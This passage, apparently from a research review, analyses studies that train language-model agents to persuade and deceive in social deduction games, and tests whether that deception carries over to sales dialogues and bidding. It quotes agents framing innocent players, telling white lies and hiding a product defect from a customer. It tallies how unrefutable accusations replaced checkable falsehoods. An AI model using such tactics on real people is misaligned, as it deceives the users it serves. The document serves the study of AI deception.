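In the mixed games, the evil side in Avalon gained the most, nearly doubling its win rate. Evil players need others to approve teams that include them, so getting people to agree out loud may be especially useful. The other changes were under 6 points, and chance could explain several of them.

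The One Night Werewolf figures for the two sides may also be swapped. The paper gives an overall win rate for each agent, which should reflect how often it played on each side. The overall rates do so in Werewolf and Avalon, but in One Night Werewolf they fit only if about four in five players were werewolves, and the rules allow just one in five. If the two columns are swapped, the werewolves gained nearly 6 points and the village side did not improve.

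The training mattered, since asking an untrained model to make each draft more persuasive achieved little, with evil players in Avalon winning 20 percent of team games. Nearly all the benefit came from training the refiner to elicit wanted replies. A refiner trained only to do that won 42 percent as the evil side, while one trained only to avoid unwanted replies won 20 percent.

The refiner steered the conversation toward the desired replies. The team measured how close the next player's actual reply was in meaning to those replies, on a scale where identical texts score 1. The score rose from 0.53 before training to 0.73 after. The rewritten statements also got longer, which may have given the next speaker more to repeat.

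Sixteen volunteers each played five games of Werewolf with six agents. The basic agent received 1.58 votes per game from the human player without the refiner and 1.08 with it. The refiner evidently influences human players too. This doesn't show that it helps agents deceive them, because most agents in these games were on the majority side, where getting fewer votes means convincing people of something true.

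### What the refiner rewrote

The Stackelberg team published one example from each game, showing the draft, the rewrite and the next player's reply, but did not count lies.

In the Werewolf example, the speaker is the seer and has found that Player 5 is a werewolf. The draft states both facts. In the rewrite, the seer leaves them out, which keeps its role secret from the werewolves. It argues instead that Player 4's attack on Player 1 looked like a diversion and that Player 5's "quick, silent agreement" was suspicious. This is partly a lie, because Player 5 had agreed out loud. Player 3 accepts the argument and promises to vote against Player 5.

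In one Avalon example, an evil player wants a place on the next mission. In the draft message, the player says "I am good" and asks for trust. In the rewrite, the player drops that lie and calls their inclusion a calculated risk, since a successful mission would prove their loyalty and a failed one would narrow down the suspects. The player adds, "I give you my word I will pass." The argument is misleading, because an evil player can let a mission succeed to look loyal. The next player to speak, the Assassin, says this reasoning is convincing, but the Assassin is on the same side and already knows the first player is evil, so the example doesn't show anyone being fooled.

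The One Night Werewolf example is the least successful. The speaker began as the robber and stole Player 5's werewolf card, so Player 5 is no longer a werewolf. In the draft, the speaker accuses Player 5. In the rewrite, the speaker presents a theory about the night's swaps, leaves out their own, and casts suspicion on an innocent villager. Player 5 answers that the logic "seems off." The speaker wanted Player 5 to sound confused, and this reply comes close, but it also casts doubt on the speaker.

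In the first two examples, the refiner replaced the claim that was easiest to check with an argument. That claim was true in one example and false in the other. If the refiner does this regularly, training could reduce outright falsehoods while making the agent's speech more misleading. Three examples chosen by the researchers are too few to tell.

### Steering a vote

Zhang, Zhai and colleagues, whose results with outcome rewards were so unsteady, got clearer improvements by rewarding changes in other players' decisions. Their general formula is

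$$R_{\text{inf}} = \frac{1}{|E|}\sum_{(i,t)\in E} m(u_{i,t},\, A_{-i,t+1},\, z)$$

where *E* is the set of messages that count, *u* is what the speaker was trying to bring about, *A* is what the other players then did and *z* is the true set of roles. The function *m* scores how far those actions went in the intended direction, and differs from game to game.

They first trained a model to play the Minion in One Night Werewolf, who is on the werewolf's side and knows who the werewolf is. The model chose a target other than the werewolf, and its reward rose as more of the other players voted for that target and fewer voted for the werewolf. This is close to rewarding framing by definition, since the Minion knows that its target isn't the werewolf.

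| Model | Votes for the chosen target | Votes that spared the werewolf | Wins for the werewolf's side |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-7B | +28.7 | +36.5 | +48.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | +11.8 | +12.2 | +16.5 |
| GLM-4-9B | +5.8 | +3.4 | +5.8 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | +3.2 | +3.4 | +6.1 |
| Qwen3-4B | +2.1 | +3.3 | +4.1 |

The table gives changes in percentage points between the first 20 and the last 20 training steps. All five models improved, but three only slightly. The differences between models may just reflect variation between runs, because four runs with Qwen2.5-7B gave gains in target votes of 7.0, 10.9, 16.5 and 26.3 points. Qwen2.5-7B also learned to write much longer messages. DeepSeek-7B improved more with a smaller increase in length, so longer messages explain at most part of the improvement.

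A test in Avalon isolated the effect of a single message. The other players voted on a proposed team, read one message from the trained model and voted again. For example, if the model's goal was to get the team approved and the yes votes rose from one of four players to three, the share voting its way rose by 0.5. The reward combined this shift with whether the final decision matched the model's goal. The first vote shows how the players would have voted without the message, which Ye and colleagues' grading rules did not account for.

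Training raised the rate of intended decisions for all five models, by 10.6 to 21.3 points. These gains are more even than those in the Minion's task, probably because the message had to affect only one decision, made immediately afterward. They are good evidence that a model can learn to change other models' votes, but they don't show how it does so. Zhang and colleagues say that a message might work through evidence, clear wording, repetition, confidence or a weakness of the particular model reading it.

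### Training a whole side

Zhang and colleagues then combined influence with a reward for reading other players correctly, and trained all the players on the good side together in full games. The combined reward is

$$R = \lambda_1 R_{\text{read}} + \lambda_2 R_{\text{inf}} + \lambda_3 R_{\text{aux}} - \lambda_4 P_{\text{format}} - \lambda_5 P_{\text{leak}}$$

*R*<sub>read</sub> scores the players' private guesses about hidden roles. If there are three werewolves and a player names three suspects, two of them correctly, the score is 0.67. *R*<sub>inf</sub> scores whether others follow the speaker in voting out a werewolf, and *R*<sub>aux</sub> covers useful events such as removing an opponent. The first penalty is for answers that the program cannot read. The second is for illegally revealing hidden information in public, so even a true statement can be penalized. The formula has no penalty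 for making false statements.

The good side's win rate rose during training, even though this reward does not include winning. It went from about 25 percent to nearly 100 in six-player Werewolf, from about 10 to at least 95 in nine-player Werewolf, and from near zero to between 65 and 75 in Avalon. The nine-player policy also played 100 games against each of nine other models as the werewolves, and won between 72 and 96 percent of them.

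These gains are large, but they are weak evidence about influence rewards in particular, because the policy controlled a whole side here and only one seat in the outcome-only runs. He and colleagues also got large gains from training a whole team, with a reward based almost entirely on winning. A fair test would train the whole good side twice, once with each reward. Training with the reading reward alone would also help, since results from the combined reward don't show how much influence added.

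Some evidence suggests that trying to influence other players can hurt when a player judges their roles poorly. Before any training, Zhang and colleagues instructed good-side players in Werewolf to write down their beliefs about roles, to plan how to influence others, or to do both. With Qwen3-4B, planning influence alone lowered the win rate from 21 to 12 percent, while doing both raised it to 34 percent. For the other four models, planning influence alone raised the win rate, by 9 points for Qwen2.5-7B and by 2 to 2.5 points for the rest. Still, a persuasive player who suspects the wrong person could plausibly harm their own side. In Among Us, too, listening mattered more than the speaking reward.

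The influence scores from full games are also hard to interpret. By the end of training, they were above 0.6 in both versions of Werewolf and close to 1 in Avalon. But the policy controlled every good player, so most of the players who could follow a speaker's lead were copies of the speaker. The scores may be high because the copies had learned to coordinate, as the silent crewmates did. Sarkar and colleagues kept one fixed crewmate on the team to guard against this, but Zhang and colleagues trained all the good players together.

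### Who rated the games?

Zhang and colleagues also report that human evaluators preferred the trained policy's play. The evaluators rated complete nine-player games from 1 to 5, without knowing which version of the policy had played. Each version received 89 ratings. The average rating rose from 1.43 to 2.52 for overall value and from 1.54 to 2.70 for influence and coordination. The average for human-like play rose only from 1.64 to 2.00, a difference that could be due to chance.

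The paper says that all 178 ratings came from "invited human participants," but other passages suggest that a language model gave many of them. They mention a "scalable evaluator" and repeat the analysis without games in which Qwen3.7-Plus played the werewolves, because that model overlapped with the "evaluator model family." The evaluation included 74 matched pairs of games, or 148 games in total. If the model rated each game once, people gave only 30 of the 178 ratings.

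Even if people gave every rating, the study would provide little evidence about deception. The evaluators saw all the roles and the good players' private reasoning, so nobody could fool them about who was who. None of the five scores concerned honesty.

### More persuasive, but not known to lie more

The before-and-after votes in Avalon are the clearest evidence that a model can learn to persuade other models. None of these studies measured how the rate of false statements changed with training, so it is unknown whether the model persuades by lying more. Even the Minion can frame its target either by inventing a sighting or by making true remarks that leave out what it knows.

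He and colleagues labeled deceptive speech but trained their policy on wins and losses. *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (Wei, Desai and colleagues, 2026) studied persuasion outside these games and found that rewarding a model only for changing beliefs more than quadrupled fabrications, some of which the model did not identify as false.

Comparing Sarkar and colleagues' two strongest sets of crewmates would directly test whether the speaking reward leads crewmates to invent sightings. Both sets learned from game rewards and the listening loss, but only one also had the speaking reward. A researcher could check every sighting they report against the game's record of where everyone was. If the crewmates with the speaking reward invented more sightings, that reward would be the likely cause.

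## How training changes the form and frequency of lies

Win rates, votes and beliefs can show that a policy has become more persuasive, but they don't measure how often it deceives. He and colleagues counted deceptive speeches at four stages in the training of Qwen3-4B: before training, after it imitated winning turns, and after 180 and 240 updates with a reward for winning.

### Labeling the speeches

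At each stage the policy played the same 720 deals, half of them on the hidden side. The labeling model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, gave each of the policy's public speeches any of twelve labels that applied. Five of the labels concern deception or evasion:

- a false claim about the speaker's own role
- a false statement about the game that the speaker knows to be false
- framing
- a white lie, meaning agreement, praise, thanks or reassurance that the speaker's knowledge or next vote contradicts
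- evading a question or an accusation

The other seven cover such things as truthfully disclosing private information, citing evidence and calling for a vote against someone.

One speech can have several labels. Suppose Ben, in the example game, had claimed to be the seer and said he had found that Carla was a werewolf. That speech would contain a false role claim, a known falsehood and framing.

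Every label had to include a word-for-word quotation, and this rule removed 68 of 19,798 labels. The rule catches invented quotations, but not real quotations that the labeling model misread or lies that it missed. When He and colleagues checked labels by hand, they reported no result for known falsehoods, so those counts are less reliable than the counts for framing and white lies.

### More framing, fewer known falsehoods

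| Hidden side | Untrained | After imitation | After 180 updates | After 240 updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speeches that frame a known innocent | 17% | 22% | 34% | 40% |
| Speeches with a known falsehood, without Undercover | 20% | 13% | 8% | 7% |
| Speeches with a white lie | 7% | 10% | 6% | 3% |
| Games won against Gemma-3-27B | 46% | 52% | 74% | 64% |

At every stage, framing became more common and known falsehoods became less common. Much of the fall in falsehoods came from imitation, before the policy had received any reward for winning. Some of the untrained model's false statements may have been the result of confusion, since imitation also made its speech more coherent. But confusion can't explain the later decline, because incoherent speech rose from 5 to 11 percent between imitation and update 180 while falsehoods kept falling.

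The falsehood rates exclude Undercover, where hidden players blend in by describing the majority's word as if it were their own. Each such description counts as a known falsehood, and after 180 updates, half of the hidden players' speeches in this game contained one. Excluding the game makes sense because a move that the rules nearly require could dominate the rates, but it also makes the decline look more certain than it is. If Undercover supplied a sixth of the hidden side's speeches, including it would raise the rate at 180 updates from 8 to 15 percent. The overall rate would then have fallen since imitation only if more than a quarter of the hidden side's Undercover speeches were already false after imitation, a figure that He and colleagues don't give.

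All these rates come from a single training run of one model. The ten lighter runs reproduced the changes that a program can count, such as better-aimed votes and more copying, but He and colleagues don't report deception labels for those runs.

### Accusations that nobody can refute

He and colleagues attribute the shift to what the other players can check. In Resistance, everyone knows who went on each mission and how many sabotage cards turned up. A spy who denies being on a failed mission contradicts this record, and the next speaker can point that out. After 240 updates, one spy instead said of a loyal player, "Robert's consistent push for himself is very suspicious." Players can check whether Robert asked for a place on the team, but they can't use the record to settle whether that is suspicious.

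A reward for winning could teach this preference if vague accusations win more games than denials that other players can expose. The explanation is therefore plausible, but the labels don't test it, because they record whether the speaker knew a statement was false, not whether anyone else could find out. A spy's false claim to have played a success card is hard to disprove because the cards are secret, and so is a werewolf's claim to be the seer. If He and colleagues are right, falsehoods that contradict the public record should have declined most. A simple check would be to sort the labeled falsehoods by whether they contradict that record.

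The same policy plays both sides, so part of the rise in framing may also be a habit carried over from the majority side, where it learned to name suspects and gather votes against them. When a villager says "I'm leaning toward" and adds a name, this is an honest guess, but when a werewolf says it about a villager, it counts as deceptive framing. This habit is unlikely to explain the whole rise, because the majority side's calls for votes fell from 32 to 14 percent of speeches between updates 180 and 240 while framing continued to increase.

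### Borrowing the opponents' words

For a time, the hidden players also copied what their opponents said. He et al. counted a speech as a near-copy of an earlier one if at least 60 percent of the different words in the two speeches appeared in both. The hidden players copied an opponent in 2 percent of their speeches after imitation, 45 percent after 120 updates and 3 percent after 240.

One game of Chameleon shows why this can work. The players' clues were "wool," "south," "fiber," "soft" and "wool." The Chameleon, which didn't know the secret word, gave the last clue by repeating the first. Donald, an ordinary citizen, then said that "south" was a huge outlier and that Laura, who had given it, was probably the Chameleon. Donald had made an honest mistake, but the real Chameleon framed Laura by repeating his argument almost word for word. All five players, including Laura, voted for her,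 and the Chameleon won.

Copied speeches could fool the players at the table and still look odd to an outside reader. Another model rated how believable the policy's players were, from 0 to 10. Its average rating across both sides fell from 6.5 after imitation to 5.5 after 120 updates, when copying peaked, and returned to 6.5 after 240.

It isn't clear why the main run stopped copying. In the ten lighter runs, 45 to 59 percent of speeches, counting both sides, were still near-copies at the final update. Those runs had played half as many games as the main run, so they might have stopped copying later.

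### Did the amount of deception change?

He and colleagues conclude that training changed how the hidden players deceive rather than how much. The change in form is well supported for the main run, but whether the amount changed depends on what counts as deception. Between imitation and update 240, framing nearly doubled and known falsehoods nearly halved, so a researcher could report a sharp rise in deception by counting only framing, or a sharp fall by counting only known falsehoods.

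The three rates set limits on the total but don't add up to it, because the same speech can appear in more than one. After imitation, 22 percent of the hidden side's speeches contained framing and 10 percent a white lie, so at most 32 percent contained either. After 240 updates, 40 percent contained framing. If the labels are accurate, speeches with at least one of these two forms must have become more common.

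Including known falsehoods makes the total uncertain again. After imitation, between 22 and 45 percent of speeches contained at least one of the three forms, depending on how much the forms overlapped. After 240 updates, the range was 40 to 50 percent. The change in the total could therefore be anywhere from a 5-point fall to a 28-point rise, even ignoring that one of the rates omits Undercover. He et al. could settle this by publishing the share of speeches with at least one deceptive label.

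The published results also include no rate for evasion and no separate rate for false role claims. The missing evasion rate may matter a great deal, because untrained models in the Among Us games that Milkowski and Weninger studied deceived mainly by equivocating, and did so more under social pressure. If Qwen3-4B plays similarly, the published rates leave out its most common kind of deception.

These counts do not measure skill. Between updates 180 and 240, the hidden side framed innocent players more often but won less, partly because the spies in Resistance stopped sabotaging many of their missions.

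Outside social deduction games, *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) reports a nearly opposite pattern, in which lies worked better but took much the same form. Before training, agents with an incentive to deceive did so in 51 percent of cases. Rewarding outcomes produced no clear increase, though more training might have had a clearer effect. Supervised fine-tuning on dialogues graded for deception raised the success rate of lies in a control condition from 41 to 77 percent. The rate reached 76 percent even when the grading was meant to favor honesty, so the dialogues themselves are a more likely cause than the direction of the reward. These results are a good reason to measure the frequency, form and success of lies separately.

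### Winning without lowering suspicion

One way to measure whether deception succeeds is to ask the listeners what they believe. Mirakhor (2026), in *Towards Socially Intelligent Multi-Agent Systems*, did this with AmongUs-X, a benchmark in which 21 language models played 8,718 games of Among Us. Mirakhor did not train any of them for the game, so the results can't show what reinforcement learning does to deception, but they do show how much a model's success at winning can differ from its success at deceiving.

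In every meeting, each crewmate gives the probability that each other player is an imposter, once before anyone speaks and once just before the vote. An imposter's deceptive efficacy is the average fall in the crewmates' suspicion of it:

$$\Delta S_i = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\left[b_j^{\text{before}}(i) - b_j^{\text{after}}(i)\right]$$

Here *b*<sub>j</sub>(i) is crewmate *j*'s estimate of the probability that player *i* is an imposter, and *n* is the number of crewmates. Suppose one crewmate's suspicion of the imposter falls from 0.30 to 0.20 and another's rises from 0.40 to 0.60. The score is the average of 0.10 and −0.20, or −0.05. It is negative because the crewmates' average suspicion rose during the meeting.

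When each model played against copies of itself, all 21 had negative average scores, from −0.005 to −0.167. Imposters still won about a quarter of the games, and their win rate depended mostly on the set-up.

| Players | Imposters' win rate | Average deceptive efficacy |
|---|---|---|
| Four crewmates, one imposter | 7% | −0.090 |
| Five crewmates, one imposter | 8% | −0.109 |
| Four crewmates, two imposters | 54% | −0.059 |
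| Five crewmates, two imposters | 35% | −0.053 |

Adding a second imposter multiplied the win rate several times but hardly changed the effect on suspicion. A policy rewarded for winning could therefore gain far more from good kills and a partner's help than from better lies.

Mirakhor then paired different models and compared their win-based ratings with these measures. Crewmates' ratings correlated strongly with how well they identified imposters (0.81). Imposters' ratings had a correlation of only 0.22 with deceptive efficacy, and this may be due to chance. Their ratings had a correlation of 0.47 with a score that combines kills and survival, which is not surprising because imposters win mostly by killing crewmates and staying alive.

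In games between copies of the same model, Mirakhor describes the imposters' win rate as essentially the same regardless of deceptive efficacy, but the thesis's table gives a correlation of 0.65 between the two. This doesn't show that better lying led to more wins, because the same model also played the crewmates. A model that is bad at finding imposters makes it easier for them to win and also keeps suspicion low, so the games between different models are the better test.

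Mirakhor's conclusion that imposters win without successfully deceiving anyone, at least as this score defines deception, goes too far. The score compares suspicion before and after a whole meeting, in which the crewmates also share what they have seen. If their evidence alone would have raised suspicion from 0.30 to 0.80 but a lie held it to 0.40, the imposter scores −0.10 for a lie that may have saved it. An average can also hide successes. The model that averaged −0.005 had a standard deviation of 0.15 over 311 observations, so its imposters must have lowered suspicion in some meetings.

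AmongUs-X also makes some lies harder and others easier. Its program checks claims about where players were and warns the listeners when it detects a lie. It also gives imposters an alibi and three lies to choose from, and makes them try again if they incriminate themselves. When the check on imposters' speeches was on, 55 percent of their statements contained a deceptive alibi, compared with 18 percent when it was off. The benchmark therefore doesn't reliably measure how often models lie without such interventions.

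### Cues in the wording

A werewolf that persuades the other players may still be detectable to a careful reader. In the Mafia games that Kao and colleagues studied, the detector found at least one mafia player after one day in 31 percent of the language models' games and 46 percent of the human games. By the fourth day, it had done so in 78 percent of the models' games and 63 percent of the human games. Only 17 games lasted that long, so the reversal could easily be chance, but the models may not remain harder to detect than people in long games.

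*Tells of a Lying Machine* looks for cues in 5,404 speeches by 12 models, none of which the researchers trained for the game. It compares ordinary werewolves with ordinary villagers, leaving out seers and other special roles because they have different things to talk about. The werewolves used more words expressing certainty and also more expressing uncertainty, so they did not simply sound more confident. Both differences were tiny, at about 0.07 dictionary matches per 100 words. The werewolves also seemed more emotional, but that difference disappeared without a single Chinese word, *tai* ("too"), as in "too much of a coincidence."

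Human raters who didn't know the players' roles noticed more. On a scale from 0 to 3, they scored werewolves 0.42 points higher for over-explaining and 0.32 points higher for trying to look trustworthy. Five language models, each reading one speech at a time, guessed the speaker's side correctly 61 to 70 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for random guessing.

These may be signs of playing a werewolf rather than of lying, since nobody checked whether the speeches were true. A simple text classifier distinguished the werewolf side from ordinary villagers 88 percent of the time, but it also distinguished seers, witches and other special roles from ordinary villagers 90 percent of the time, although all of those players are on the same side. It was probably picking up what each role talks about rather than whether the player was lying.

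Reinforcement learning could weaken such cues without improving the lies. A werewolf that repeats a villager's speech sounds like a villager, so a detector that relies on style would probably do worse against the copying policy at update 120 than against the imitation model. A drop in its accuracy would partly reflect copying rather than better lies. Asking the other players what they believe avoids this problem.

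### How well frontier models already bluff

Qwen3-4B is small, and much larger models can already carry out elaborate deceptions. *The benchmark where AIs have to lie to win* (Patel, 2026) reports on 386 games of Blood on the Clocktower, a relative of Werewolf with many special roles. The evil team has a Demon, who kills a player each night, and minions who help. The good team wins by executing the Demon. In each game, copies of one model played the whole good team and copies of another played the evil team.

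GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, ranked first. Its rating was about 430 Elo points above that of Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, which corresponds to winning 92 percent of their games. This is rapid progress, but the rating combines lying on the evil team with seeing through lies on the good team. *El benchmark donde las IA mienten para ganar* (Blanco, 2026), a secondhand summary of Patel's results, attributes OpenAI's lead to the good team, where its models were more skeptical of isolated evidence. It reports that OpenAI's and Anthropic's models were nearly level on the evil team. If that is right, the ranking mainly reflects differences in how well the models detect deception.

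Patel's examples of individual games are more informative about bluffing, although Patel chose them because they were impressive. In one, GPT-6 Astra's Demon claimed to be the Investigator, a good role that receives information about who might be evil. One of its minions, whose power didn't require staying alive, privately suggested that the Demon accuse that minion. The Demon did so, and the good players executed the minion. A good player whose role reveals executed players' identities then confirmed that the minion had been evil. The Demon became the most trusted player at the table, and its team won.

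The Demon made a false claim about its role but a true accusation, which was convincing because the good team could check it. Under He and colleagues' definitions, this accusation would not count as framing. Their 4-billion-parameter policy had moved toward accusations that nobody could refute, while GPT-6 Astra gained more trust from one that the good team could confirm.

In another game, Claude Opus 5.5 played the evil team against Claude Opus 4.6. The good players had correctly identified Jules as the Demon and were about to execute Jules. One of them, Harper, was the Saint, whose execution would make the evil team win. A minion knew that it would become the new Demon if Jules died, so the game would continue. It joined the calls for Jules's execution and proposed that the village execute Harper next if the game didn't end. Harper agreed, calling this a fair deal.

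The minion told the truth about Jules, but the test it proposed was deceptive. The good players expected the game to end if Jules was the Demon, so if it continued, they would take that as evidence that Harper had lied. Counting false statements could miss most of this plan, because the minion left the village to draw the false conclusion itself.

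## Whether learned deception carries over to new opponents and tasks

A model that learns to lie well as a werewolf may fail to fool a new opponent, and it may still answer a customer honestly. He et al. tested their Qwen3-4B policy against an opponent and in games it had not seen in training, and in conversations outside games. Most of these tests cover a single training run, but they are the most direct evidence on how far deception learned from a reward for winning can carry over.

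### A new opponent

The policy had trained against Gemma-3-27B. The new opponent was Qwen3.8-27B, and each figure below covers 360 games.

| Side the policy played, and its opponent | Untrained | After imitation | After 180 updates | After 240 updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority side, against Gemma-3-27B | 26.1% | 44.4% | 61.1% | 66.4% |
| Majority side, against Qwen3.8-27B | 30.8% | 40.8% | 57.2% | 54.2% |
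| Hidden side, against Gemma-3-27B | 45.8% | 51.9% | 74.4% | 63.9% |
| Hidden side, against Qwen3.8-27B | 26.7% | 37.5% | 37.5% | 35.6% |

Between imitation and update 180, the majority side gained about 17 points against Gemma and 16 against the new opponent. The hidden side gained 22.5 points against Gemma and nothing against the new opponent. With this many games, the hidden side's real change against the new opponent could be around 7 points in either direction, but a gain as large as the one against Gemma would have been obvious.

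He and colleagues suggest that the policy's deception had adapted to its training opponent, which is plausible because it trained against one fixed model. But the two sides also differ in whom they have to persuade. The policy played every seat on its team in these tests, so it mostly had to persuade copies of itself when it played the majority side, and the opponent when it played the hidden side. Replacing Gemma therefore changed the hidden side's audience far more, and some of the majority side's apparent transfer may just reflect the policy having learned to coordinate with itself.

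Qwen3.8-27B may also be harder to fool, since even the untrained model won far fewer games as the hidden side against it than against Gemma. That can't be the whole explanation, though, because imitation raised the win rate against Qwen3.8-27B by 11 points, which shows there was room for an improvement that reinforcement learning didn't produce.

In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) distinguish conditioned deception, a learned response to a cue, from tactical deception, an action chosen for its effect on someone else's beliefs. They give the example of a dog that whines at the door as if it needs the toilet, then goes out and plays. If the dog keeps whining at an owner who clearly doesn't believe it, it has probably just learned that whining opens the door.

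The flat win rate against Qwen3.8-27B fits the explanation that the policy learned habits that worked on Gemma, but it is weak evidence for it, because a policy that adapts its deception to the listener can also lose to a better listener. A more direct test would keep the game and opponent the same and vary only what the listeners believe. For instance, a player could announce that they had seen through the policy's story, and the researchers could check whether the policy changed it.

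Training against several opponents might produce deception that works more widely, as He and colleagues propose. Ye and colleagues got better results against GPT-4o by training against a mixed group of opponents than by self-play, but the group included GPT-4o, so this didn't test the agent against a new opponent.

### New games

In two of the three held-out games, the hidden side did very well against Gemma for a while and then got worse. The Chameleon won 58 of 60 games after 180 updates but only 40 after 240, and the Resistance spies' wins fell even more steeply. Together, these two roles lost 43 more games at update 240 than at update 180, while the hidden side across all six games lost only about 38 more. The other four hidden roles together must have improved slightly, so the decline was confined to roles the policy had never practiced.

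Little of this rise and fall seems to involve deception.

| What the policy did in held-out games | Untrained | After imitation | After 180 updates | After 240 updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resistance spies sabotaged the mission | 82% | 64% | 98% | 60% |
| A caught Chameleon named the secret word | 61% | 78% | 92% | 37% |

A spy who always sabotages may even be easier to identify, and naming the secret word requires working it out from other players' clues. The policy got better at both sabotage and naming the word, then worse, which could explain most of the change in its results even if its skill at lying stayed the same. Its invalid moves also increased, from 0.6 percent of its actions in held-out games after imitation to 8.7 percent after 240 updates.

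Some of the deceptive style carried over to the new games. The Chameleon that borrowed Donald's accusation and the spy that called Robert's behavior suspicious were both playing games the policy had never trained on. But the published framing rates combine all six games, so they don't show how common framing was in the new ones.

He and colleagues also entered the policy in a tournament of 17 competitive games against nine other models. In the hidden-role games, its rating was 71 Elo points higher than the imitation model's, which corresponds to winning about 60 percent of games against an opponent rated level with the imitation model. Its rating in bluffing games did not change significantly. If the policy had learned a general skill at bluffing, that rating should have risen too, unless those games require a different kind of bluffing from persuading players how to vote.

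### An assistant with something to hide

The AI-LieDar scenarios give a model an ordinary role in which honesty conflicts with its goal, such as selling a bag with a faulty zipper. A judge then classifies the dialogue as truthful, a partial lie or a falsification.

He et al. ran 290 of these dialogues with each version of their policy. GPT-6-Luna played the human and judged the results, so the figures can be compared with each other but not with those from other studies.

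| Result of the dialogue | Untrained | After imitation | After 180 updates | After 240 updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truthful | 15.5% | 26.2% | 20.8% | 23.9% |
| Partial lie | 22.4% | 27.2% | 39.1% | 45.3% |
| Falsification | 62.1% | 46.6% | 40.1% | 30.8% |

The first improvement came from imitation. Before imitation training, the model would tell a customer, "I can confidently say there are no known issues." Afterward, its replies were about half as long and mentioned the defect more often. This is a little surprising, since the examples it imitated came from games that stronger models had won, often by hiding something. Perhaps it also picked up those models' more careful way of speaking.

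Reinforcement learning then reduced falsification by another 16 points, with an uncertainty of about 7, and partial lies rose by nearly the same amount. A partial lie can still leave the customer with a defective bag, for example when the model praises the lining but doesn't mention the broken zipper. The share of truthful dialogues did not change significantly. Counting both kinds of deception, the model deceived the customer in 74 percent of dialogues after imitation and 76 percent after 240 updates.

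This matches what happened in the games, where known falsehoods also declined and deception that is harder to check increased. He and colleagues conclude that the same preference carried over. The match is suggestive, but there are other possible explanations. After reinforcement learning, the model did nothing in about 4 percent of its turns, compared with 0.1 percent before, and a judge might count some of that silence as concealment. Reinforcement learning on any short, competitive conversation might also make a model vaguer.

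A comparison run on games without hidden roles would help to separate these explanations, but He and colleagues don't report one. It would start from the same imitation model and use the same reward for winning and number of updates, but every player's role would be public. If falsification still gave way to partial lies, practice at hiding a role would not be the cause; otherwise, the hidden roles would be the likely cause. A second comparison could keep the original games but train the policy only on the majority side, where it would hear many lies but have less reason to tell them. Each version would need several runs, because results on held-out games varied so much between runs.

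AI-LieDar gives the model a reason to conceal something, and the model was already deceptive in most dialogues before it was trained on games. The test can therefore show whether training changes how the model deceives under pressure, but not whether the model has begun to deceive people when it has no reason to.

### Strategies that agents write for themselves

Agents can also learn to deceive without changes to the model, by writing advice to read before their next attempt. *Evolving Deception* gives the clearest evidence that such advice can work in new situations.

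Its agents bid for contracts in 50 scenarios. In one, a client wants an online shop within 14 days for at most $5,000. One bidder would charge $3,500 but needs 21 days, and the other needs 10 days but charges at least $6,500. Neither can meet both conditions, but the client sees only what they say. After a session, the agent reads the result, considers why it won or lost, and rewrites its strategy. GPT-4o plays the client and also checks the bidders' statements against their real abilities. In a sample of 50 sessions, GPT-4o chose the same winner as human experts 96 percent of the time.

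Six models each made one such revision without being told whether to lie. Their average win rate rose from 6 to 37 percent. Deceptive claims were already common before the revision, appearing in 48 percent of turns, and afterward they appeared in 63 percent.

In the transfer test, three of the models developed a strategy in one scenario and used it in nine others. They were told to revise their strategies toward deception in some cases and toward honesty in others. Agents with no revised strategy won 11 to 22 percent of the time. Gemini and Qwen won every time with their deceptive strategies, while Qwen won 67 percent of the time with the strategy it had revised toward honesty. The paper concludes that deception is a general skill and that honesty has to be adapted to each situation.

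This may be true, since "promise whatever the client asks for" is good advice in any scenario where the client can't check, whereas an honest bidder has to find a real advantage each time. But the evidence is limited. The gap between 100 and 67 percent is three scenarios out of nine, and the instructions in this test explicitly allowed misrepresentation. In the main comparison of strategies, even honesty-guided agents made deceptive claims in about 40 percent of their turns. With honesty guidance, Gemini and Kimi made more than five such claims per session, compared with fewer than four for agents that had revised their strategy without guidance.

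A single revision also can't show whether the deception would keep increasing with repeated revision, level off, or fail once clients learned to be suspicious. The models' weights never change, so deleting the written strategy restores the original agent. The deception transferred as written advice, which is easier to find and remove than a habit spread through a model's weights.

In *Triadic Werewolf*, Mittal (2026) studied a similar process over a series of games. This version of Werewolf adds a Jester, who wins only if the other players vote the Jester out. The Jester therefore has to look guilty, which reverses the usual deception. After each game, the model writes down what worked and what to avoid, and the next Jester reads these notes.

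| Model playing every role | Jester's win rate without notes | Jester's win rate with notes |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 30% | 70% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 40% | 60% |
| GPT-4.1 | 70% | 60% |
| GPT-4.1, roles shuffled between games | 63% | 93% |

Each figure in the first three rows comes from only ten games, so even DeepSeek's gain could be partly luck. The Jester also had the same name in all of those games. Mittal fixed this in the last row by assigning roles at random, and used about 30 games per figure, so that result is much stronger evidence that the notes helped.

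Most of the advice in DeepSeek's notes was for the Jester to imitate a werewolf. One note suggested voting against someone other than the main suspect, but only once the main suspect was out, to look like a werewolf and not a villager. That advice depends on what listeners will infer. But the listeners were easy to fool, since in the shuffled games with notes, GPT-4.1's werewolves voted for the Jester on the first day 93 percent of the time, even though their instructions had warned them that this makes them lose.

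Mittal warns that the same process could produce deceptive instructions for use outside games, but didn't test this. Most of the notes would make little sense elsewhere because they give advice specific to the game, such as how to look like a werewolf.

### Dishonesty that spreads from wrong answers

Changing a model's weights to train it on one task can affect its behavior far outside that task. In emergent misalignment, a model trained on a narrow kind of bad behavior, such as writing insecure code, also begins to behave badly in unrelated situations.

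In *LLMs Deceive Unintentionally*, Hu, Wang and colleagues (2025) asked whether this includes dishonesty. They trained Llama-3.1-8B with supervised fine-tuning on correct, subtly wrong or severely wrong answers about code, mathematics and medicine. They then tested it on MASK, a benchmark that first establishes what a model believes and then gives it a reason to say something else.

On the part of MASK that supplies the relevant facts, the honesty score was 56.9 after training on correct mathematics and 34.3 after training on wrong mathematics. The scores for correct and wrong medicine were 55.1 and 38.0. On the part about spreading disinformation, training on insecure code lowered the score from 71.2 to 36.8, but training on wrong mathematics raised it.

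A second benchmark, DeceptionBench, checks whether a model's final answer contradicts its own reasoning.

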